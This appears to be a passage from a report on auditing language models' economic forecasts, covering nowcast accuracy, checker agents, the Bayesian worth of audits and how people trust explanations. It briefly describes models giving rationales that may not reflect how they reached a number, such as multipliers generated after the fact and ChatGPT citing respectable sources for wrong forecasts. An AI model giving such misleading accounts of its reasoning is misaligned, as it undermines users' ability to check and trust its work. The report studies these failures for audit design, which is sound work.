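The human result may not carry over to language models. Someone who spends two minutes on a tournament question will often write a vague rationale and make a poor forecast, so the two are correlated. A model can write a specific, well-organised rationale for almost any forecast, so the warning signs that work for people may be rarer or less informative in models' rationales.

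The evidence from general forecasting is indirect and mixed. Asking for structured reasoning in Prophet Arena, or letting the Eternis model reason before it answered, made little difference to accuracy. GPT-5.1's reasons did help the second model in Yuan and colleagues' study improve its forecasts, but that result doesn't show that forecasts have smaller errors when their rationales look better to an auditor.

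### Level with the consensus, but not on inflation

The accuracy record for economic nowcasts is better documented. The score that Zhao and colleagues use is indirect, because it measures how well a nowcast anticipates share prices. They take the gap between an agent's last nowcast and the consensus, and use past data to estimate how far that gap would move US share prices if it proved correct. They then compare this estimate with the real move, from five minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it. The consensus, by definition, predicts no move:

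score = (consensus's squared error − agent's squared error) ÷ (sum of the two)

The scores are easier to read as differences in squared error. For releases from December 2025 to May 2026, they were:

| | Score | Squared error relative to the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | 1% lower |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | 6% higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | 6% higher |
| Statistical model using only past values | −0.118 | 27% higher |
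| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | 28% higher |

GPT-5's tie with the consensus is somewhat fragile. When the team used nowcasts from the day before each release, GPT-5 scored −0.017. On releases from 9 July to 7 August 2026, it scored −0.118, although one month is too short to show a decline. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A model could match the consensus's accuracy by copying its forecasts, and its rationales would then be irrelevant to its accuracy. The team found little sign of copying. Across all four agents, the final nowcast was typically 0.42 standard deviations from the consensus, where one standard deviation is the usual size of a surprise in that indicator. The gap also did not close as the release approached. These are averages, so they don't rule out copying on particular releases.

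The agents did best on production and housing, where GPT-5 scored +0.057 on production and Qwen3-235B scored +0.060 on housing. They did poorly on inflation and consumer spending, with two inflation measures and retail sales accounting for 87% of the average agent's shortfall. The consensus was hard to improve on in these areas, missing consumer-price inflation by at most 0.1 percentage points in four of the five months.

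GPT-5 was the only agent to improve on the consensus for consumer prices, yet it lost 40% of its stakes in simulated bets on February's and March's inflation. The Cleveland Fed's nowcast gained 92%. GPT-5's score and betting results differ because the score uses only the last nowcast before each release, whereas the team placed a bet every hour. GPT-5's last nowcast for March was exactly right at 3.3%, but its median nowcast from 2 to 7 April was 2.5%. Someone who asked GPT-5 a few days before the release would probably have received a much worse forecast than they would expect from its score, so an audit should include rationales from the whole period.

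### AI and skilled human forecasters

In general forecasting, the best AI systems are now close in accuracy to the best human forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares these systems with superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The top system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, that probability was 14% to 16%.

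Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that some of the benchmark's "market" questions need little judgement. One example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which climate data can largely answer. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but the objection matters for an audit of reasoning because looking up a trend requires less economic judgement than predicting how a central bank will respond to it.

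*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, looked at 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, which gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. It found that none of them, including Cassi and the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten the price after allowing for the number of tests. A system could therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the price, whatever reasons it gave.

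Metaculus, a forecasting website, has people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, which avoids comparing the AI systems with old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places in summer 2026, and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

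De Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but a year later, in August, judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were close. By then, de Neufville was working with an AI forecasting company.

ForecastBench includes economic data, but neither its headline result nor the Metaculus one is specific to economics. The results also don't show whether the AI systems' reasons were good. But they make it harder to argue that a forecast is probably wrong just because a language model made it.

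### Which misses could a check have caught?

The errors in the live nowcasts are a more direct way to see what an audit could add. The agents returned only numbers, so the causes have to be inferred. One way to separate avoidable errors from surprises is to split each miss in two:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − consensus) + (consensus − outcome)

The first part is the agent's error relative to professional economists. The second part surprised the economists too, so a check before the release would be unlikely to find it. The split is rough because economists may have paid-for data that the agent lacked, and because they can all overlook the same public fact.

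A program could have caught the error in the unemployment nowcast without such a calculation or any economic judgement. Qwen3-235B gave an outdated figure of 3.9% in both of the months scored, while the official rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. The first month's official figure was already public by the second month. The US unemployment rate rarely moves by more than 0.2 points in a month, so comparing the nowcast with the latest official figure would have exposed the error.

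Claude Sonnet 4.5's GDP nowcast put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 4.24%, when the consensus was 2.8% and the first official figure was 1.4%. An auditor could have asked why the nowcast was so far above other forecasts, and might have found an outdated estimate or a faulty calculation. But correcting it all the way to the consensus would have removed only 1.44 points of the 2.84-point error, about half, because the consensus was itself 1.4 points above the first official figure.

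Qwen3-80B missed March 2026 inflation by 0.6 points and apparently ignored that month's energy shock, which was public well before the inflation release. Its nowcasts varied less than any other agent's in the week before the release, which a user could easily have mistaken for well-founded confidence. The Cleveland Fed's model, which uses public oil and petrol prices, correctly put March inflation at 2.8% or higher throughout the betting period. A list of recent price changes would have exposed Qwen3-80B's omission.

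Qwen3-235B made the opposite mistake with the same shock. On 4 March, it raised its inflation nowcast for February, a month that had already ended. Oil prices had risen too late to affect February's average prices much, and the official figure was 2.4%. Checking the timing of the causal claim would have caught this error without a forecast of oil prices.

The hardest cases were sudden reversals. On three releases, all four agents missed in the same direction:

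| Monthly change | Range of the four nowcasts | Consensus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods orders, February | −0.50% to +0.89% | −1.2% | −1.4% |
| Industrial production, March | +0.15% to +0.30% | +0.1% | −0.5% |
| Retail sales, March | +0.40% to +0.60% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Zhao and colleagues group these together as turning points that the agents missed by following the recent trend, but the consensus suggests an important difference between them. Economists came close on durable goods and retail sales, so much of the necessary information must have been available to them. For retail sales, that information included the rise in petrol prices, which increased petrol stations' takings. An auditor who knew about that rise could have questioned a nowcast of 0.6%. But economists, like the agents, expected industrial production to grow, and checking the agents' facts would probably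 not have revealed the coming fall.

These examples make checking look more effective than it would be in practice, because they are all known failures. A useful check must also leave good forecasts unchanged. Just before the February and March releases, every agent was more accurate than the consensus on payrolls, producer prices and the services survey. A rule that moved every unusual nowcast back to the consensus would have eliminated these gains in accuracy.

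Large departures from the consensus seem to deserve a closer look. In the July and August releases, the models' nowcasts that were furthest from the consensus were usually their least accurate. The correlation between the size of the departure and the size of the error was 0.71 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Again, this comes from only one month.

### A second agent that checks the first

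The same month included something close to a test of checking before release. Zhao and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with a team of agents built on the same model. In the team, one agent researched each figure, another derived and checked it again, and a third reconciled their answers. The results were:

| | Claude alone | Team with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Score (consensus = 0) | −0.080 | +0.020 |
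| Average relative error | 48% | 18% |
| Direction of the surprise correct | 38% | 54% |
| Average predicted surprise, in standard deviations | 0.97 | 0.26 |

The difference in the main score was not statistically significant, but the team did significantly better on a second score, which compares the nowcasts with economic surprises instead of with share prices.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the checker found faulty reasoning. The checker made almost as many web searches as the researcher, so it was also producing a second estimate. If one agent predicts a large positive surprise and the other a negative one, a figure between them will be closer to the consensus even if neither notices a mistake. The much smaller predicted surprises fit this explanation. Comparing this team with two agents that work independently and have their numbers averaged would test whether checking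 the reasons helps.

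## How should audit findings change trust in a forecast?

An audit result is evidence about a forecast, and its strength depends on how much more often good forecasts pass than bad ones. Suppose a bank calls an inflation forecast good if it lands within 0.2 percentage points of the outcome. Of 100 invented forecasts, 40 are good and 60 are bad. The audit passes 90% of the good ones and 75% of the bad ones:

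| | Good forecasts | Bad forecasts | Chance that the forecast is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 36 | 45 | 36 of 81 (44%) |
| **Fail** | 4 | 15 | 4 of 19 (21%) |

Before the audit, each forecast had a 40% chance of being good. A pass raises this to 44%, and a failure lowers it to 21%. A pass raises the chance only slightly because most bad forecasts pass too. A forecast can easily pass and still go wrong because of a strike that began after the model made it, or because the rationale left out a tax cut but got everything else right.

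If the audit passed only 40% of the bad forecasts, 24 of them would pass along with the 36 good ones. A pass would then raise the chance that a forecast is good to 60%, and a failure would lower it to 10%.

The difference matters most when the bank has to decide whether to use a forecast. If it uses only forecasts that are more likely to be good than bad, the first audit can't change its decision, because 44% and 21% are both below half. The bank could skip that audit and save the money. It could use the second audit to choose which forecasts to use.

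The same calculation is quicker in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the forecast is good by 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, and a failure multiplies them by 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4. Results from several checks can be multiplied together only if the checks catch different errors. Five such passes, each multiplying the odds by 1.2, would raise the chance from 40% to 62%. If all five checks examine the same petrol figures, they count as one check, and passing them raises the chance only to 44%.

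In this example, a failure moves the estimate much further than a pass. Similarly, in the human tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, a poor rationale was a much stronger sign of a bad forecast than an excellent rationale was of a good one.

### Measuring the pass rates

Somebody has to measure these rates by auditing live forecasts before each release, waiting for the outcomes and counting how many good and bad forecasts passed. This is slow, because 40 monthly inflation figures take more than three years to arrive. Even then, the estimates are rough. Suppose the bank has 40 outcomes, and 18 of the 24 bad forecasts had passed. The estimated pass rate for bad forecasts is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 88%. A forecast that passed would then have between a 41% and 52% chance of being good, so the audit might be nearly worthless or just good enough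 to act on.

Pooling audit results from different kinds of forecasts would be faster, but the rates at which a check catches bad forecasts probably differ too much between them. Recomputing the sums may catch many bad inflation nowcasts, which depend on arithmetic, but few bad forecasts for next year, which mostly fail because of events that nobody foresaw. The share of good forecasts also varies by model and indicator. The Qwen3-235B agent that Zhao and colleagues tested beat the consensus on housing but gave an outdated unemployment rate two months in a row.

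That share matters as much as the audit does. If 80% of a model's forecasts are good and the pass rates are the same as in the first example, a forecast that fails the audit still has a 62% chance of being good. That is higher than the chance for a forecast from the weaker model that passes.

All these figures stop being reliable when the developer replaces the model. The new model may forecast better, but it may also write more convincing explanations for its bad forecasts, and then more of them will pass the audit. The old rates are still a reasonable first guess, which the bank should replace as new outcomes arrive.

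A bank can also ruin its audit by rerunning any forecast that fails. If it allows three attempts and each has the same independent chance of passing, 98% of bad forecasts will eventually pass, along with nearly all the good ones. A pass then leaves the chance that a forecast is good at 40%, the same as before the audit.

### What to do about each finding

A failed check doesn't always mean that the forecast is useless. The right response depends on what failed:

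| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The rationale uses an outdated or wrong figure | Correct the figure and rerun the forecast |
| The number doesn't follow from the reasons | Ask for the calculation and rerun; if the gap remains, discard the explanation |
| The stated reasons didn't produce the number | Discard the explanation, but keep the number if its live record is good |
| Two related forecasts contradict each other | Use neither until someone has reconciled them, for example with the method of Yuan and colleagues |
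| The forecast depends on an event that never happened | Withhold it |
| A central claim is wrong, nobody can correct it and there is no live record | Withhold it |

Qwen3-235B's unemployment nowcast of 3.9%, for example, was outdated. The auditor should supply the official figure and run the model again. Adding the difference between the old and official figures to the forecast by hand assumes that the model built its forecast on the old figure, which the rationale can't prove. If the new nowcast moves to about the official rate, the correction has worked. If it stays at 3.9%, the model isn't using the figure it was given, and the bank should withhold the forecast. To avoid the problem with repeated attempts, the bank should fix the number of reruns in advance and keep every result.

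It can be reasonable to discard the explanation but keep the number, because a live record measures the accuracy of the numbers, however the model produced them. A bank could average such a forecast with others. It shouldn't tell its interest-rate committee that petrol is behind the rise in inflation, because the record provides no evidence for that. It should also be ready to drop the number when conditions change, since it doesn't know what the forecast depends on.

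An invented event is different, because a single false article can reverse a forecast, as Zhang and Stadie found. A model's good record with genuine news doesn't show that its forecast from a false story is reliable. If the auditor can find the article, the bank can remove it and rerun the forecast. Otherwise the bank should use the consensus or the latest official figure, at least one of which is usually available.

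Checking every rationale this carefully would take too long, so a bank that uses an open model could use internal probes to pick out the doubtful ones.

### Should track record alone decide?

One could also ignore the reasons and judge a model only by its results. Few people ask for the reasoning behind a weather forecast. Among the human forecasters, past accuracy predicted the next season's accuracy better than the quality of their rationales did. Reasons can also mislead. Alam and colleagues recorded inaccurate inflation forecasts from ChatGPT, which listed respectable sources for them.

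This argument is strong for nowcasts, where a new outcome arrives every month, but much weaker for rare events. Suppose there is a 5% chance each quarter that a recession begins. One model always gives 5% and another always gives 1%. Over five years there is a 36% chance that no recession begins, in which case the worse model has the better Brier score. A bank that relied on the record would then choose the model that underestimates the risk by a factor of five. An auditor could have asked on the first day why that model's estimate was so far below the historical rate.

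Forecasts of a policy's effects may never build a track record. If a finance ministry asks what a two-point rise in sales tax would do to employment and then decides against it, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. If the ministry goes ahead, it still won't see what employment would have been without the tax rise.

Sometimes users mainly want the explanation. Jason Furman, President Obama's top economist, says in Irwin's *AI economic research is getting really good* (2026) that if he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers today, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff economists. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, disagrees in Irwin's follow-up, *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (2026). In Bernstein's experience, much of the work is explaining new data to very busy people who need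 to know how it fits their agenda. A model's record of accurate inflation forecasts would be little evidence that it can explain data well to those people.

Without known outcomes, auditors can't measure how often bad forecasts pass an audit, so they can't tell how much a pass should increase trust. They can estimate the rate from questions with known outcomes, but a check that works for forecasts of next month's inflation may not work for forecasts of a tax rise's effects. A failed audit is easier to interpret, because a rationale that depends on a false figure is unsupported whether or not the outcome is ever known.

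If there is a relevant live record, it should set the starting probability, and the audit should adjust that probability, usually downwards. Without such a record, an audit can still justify rejecting a forecast, but finding no faults is a poor substitute for a record.

### Forecasts built to be checked

Some researchers are trying to make audits easier by changing how the forecast is made. AuditForecast, a system built by Cao and colleagues, calculates each forecast from a base probability and separate odds multipliers, which guarantees support for the forecast.

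An auditor can also change one part of the forecast's reasoning and see how much it mattered. Suppose the model starts from a base probability of 60% and doubles the odds to reach 75%. An auditor who thinks a multiplier of 1.3 is more reasonable can substitute it and get 66% without rerunning the model.

This structure doesn't seem to cost any accuracy. On live questions from two prediction markets, GPT-5.4 had these Brier scores:

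| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| AuditForecast | 0.123 | 0.087 |
| Ordinary search and reasoning | 0.134 | 0.103 |
| Market price when the model made its forecast | 0.149 | 0.106 |

The weaker models also improved, though on Kalshi they remained behind the market price.

Most of the forecasts' skill seems to come from the base probability, which is also the easiest part to check. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the updates improved this only to 0.094. For questions about share-price ranges, 92% of the forecasts assumed a standard statistical distribution for the price and calculated the chance that it would end up in the range. The forecasts differed mainly in how they estimated the size of price swings, so an auditor could focus on that estimate.

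The updates are harder to judge. After the share-price questions closed, a model judge compared GPT-5.4's updates with what happened and rated 73% as right in direction and 66% as about the right size. When the size was wrong, GPT-5.4 had usually overstated the effect. It also missed about a quarter of the important factors. For example, only about half of the forecasts included the Iran ceasefire as a factor, although news of it drove a broad rise in share prices and often appeared in GPT-5.4's search summaries.

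These ratings are less informative than they look, because a coin toss would get about half of the directions right and the judge knew the outcomes. The multipliers also may not reflect how GPT-5.4 reached its forecast. It could arrive at 75% first and then generate multipliers that produce that number, and the report would look the same.

The method is untested on official economic releases, but it should be easy to adapt. If the Cleveland Fed's inflation nowcast were 3.1% and its errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the base probability of inflation above 3% would be about 84%. Any departure from that figure in the model's forecast would have to be justified by news that the nowcast doesn't include.

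In the Philadelphia Fed working paper *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) audits an earlier stage, the search for a forecasting method. An AI agent can quickly try hundreds of methods, and one of them is bound to fit past data well. Shin's procedure uses four files: written instructions, a script the agent may edit, a scoring program it may not edit, and a log of every attempt.

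Shin used the procedure to look for a better way of combining 23 professional forecasts of euro-area growth, a task in which the simple average is famously hard to beat. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran three separate searches with 661 experiments in total. Only after they had ended did Shin add the data for 2017 to 2025 and score the chosen methods on them. The table gives each method's typical error relative to the simple average, so figures below 1 are better:

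| | Data used in the search | Later data | Later data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Run 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Run 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

All three methods looked excellent on the data used to choose them. On the later data, Run 3's method did worse than the simple average, and Run 2's lead shrank from 49% to 19%. The two successes could be luck, since the later data cover only 36 quarters and neither improvement was statistically significant. Shin also warns that the agent's model may have learned about those years in training.

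The log of the code that the agent ran is better evidence of how it arrived at each method than an explanation written afterwards. The instructions were to tune one technique and not combine it with others, though they also encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled. Run 2, the most successful, moved furthest from that technique and ended up ranking the forecasters and correcting their biases. But the log covers only the choice of method, so a user who wants to know why next quarter's forecast is 1.2% would still need to examine that forecast.

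*Traceable Multi-Agent System for Knowledge-Based Forecasting* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to forecasts that change. It presents a demonstration system that organises agents' work around diagrams of causes and effects, so that a user can look up why a forecast changed and which evidence changed it.

Another option is to have a second agent check the first. The evidence on economic forecasts falls far short of Furman's claim to Irwin that with fact-checking agents, "what comes out is completely reliable". Zhao and colleagues tested a team of agents that included a verifier. It did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, but the test covered only one month of releases, and the difference in the main score could have been chance. Furman was also talking about facts, and a forecast can be wrong even when a fact-checker confirms every figure in its rationale, for example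 because the rationale omits the month's jump in petrol prices.

### Do explanations make people trust wrong forecasts?

All of this assumes that users will respond sensibly to audit findings. Experiments on AI advice give some reason to doubt that, although they mostly test other kinds of task. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

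More recent results are less alarming but not reassuring. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people failed to correct it about three times in five, overriding it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. That small drop could easily be chance, but the data are also consistent with a fall to about 32%.

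*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that no kind of explanation significantly changed how often people followed wrong advice, though participants rated having an explanation as more helpful than having none. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations, so they can help an attentive reader.

People have some ability to tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. These figures can be read as an audit's pass rates for right and wrong answers. If 40% of the AI's answers were right, knowing that an answer had persuaded a participant to switch would raise the chance that it was right from 40% to 48%. Written explanations were most persuasive to people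 with no experience of AI, whether or not the AI was right.

Nobody appears to have run this kind of experiment with inflation or growth forecasts. The closest evidence comes from financial advice, which many people already get from AI. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) cite a survey of 836 UK retail investors in which 54% had used AI for investment information.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus for good performance. Each then saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI recommendation and could revise their choice. The final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. Adding a short rationale had no detectable effect. This suggests that many people respond to the numbers and pay little attention to the reasons, but neither recommendation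 was plainly wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rationale would have helped people reject a bad one.

Choi and colleagues also describe research on people who combine their own forecast with an algorithm's. The weight they gave the algorithm's forecast depended only weakly on how informative the algorithm was. If users of economic forecasts behave the same way, a warning that a forecast failed its audit may not change their decisions much, and a bank would do better to withhold the forecast.

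The largest experiment on economic advice is Gorodnichenko and Heil's *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026), a randomized trial with about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation, and another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Most people who talked to the assistant asked about their household budgets, and it generally told them to cut back.

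The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But it had little effect on their uncertainty, their accounts of what causes inflation or their understanding of economic concepts. People acted on the advice without becoming better able to judge it, so they would probably not have noticed if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

Professional economists are better placed to notice, but some of them worry about who will do the checking. Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, replied to Furman that the council's junior staff later ran economic policy at the Treasury and founded a budget research centre. "No model does that," she wrote. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, finds it empowering that senior people no longer have to depend on anyone, but fears that too few young experts will replace them. But Irwin reports that after Casey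 Mulligan, chief economist at the US health department, built AI tools at two federal offices, demand for their research grew and they needed more economists.
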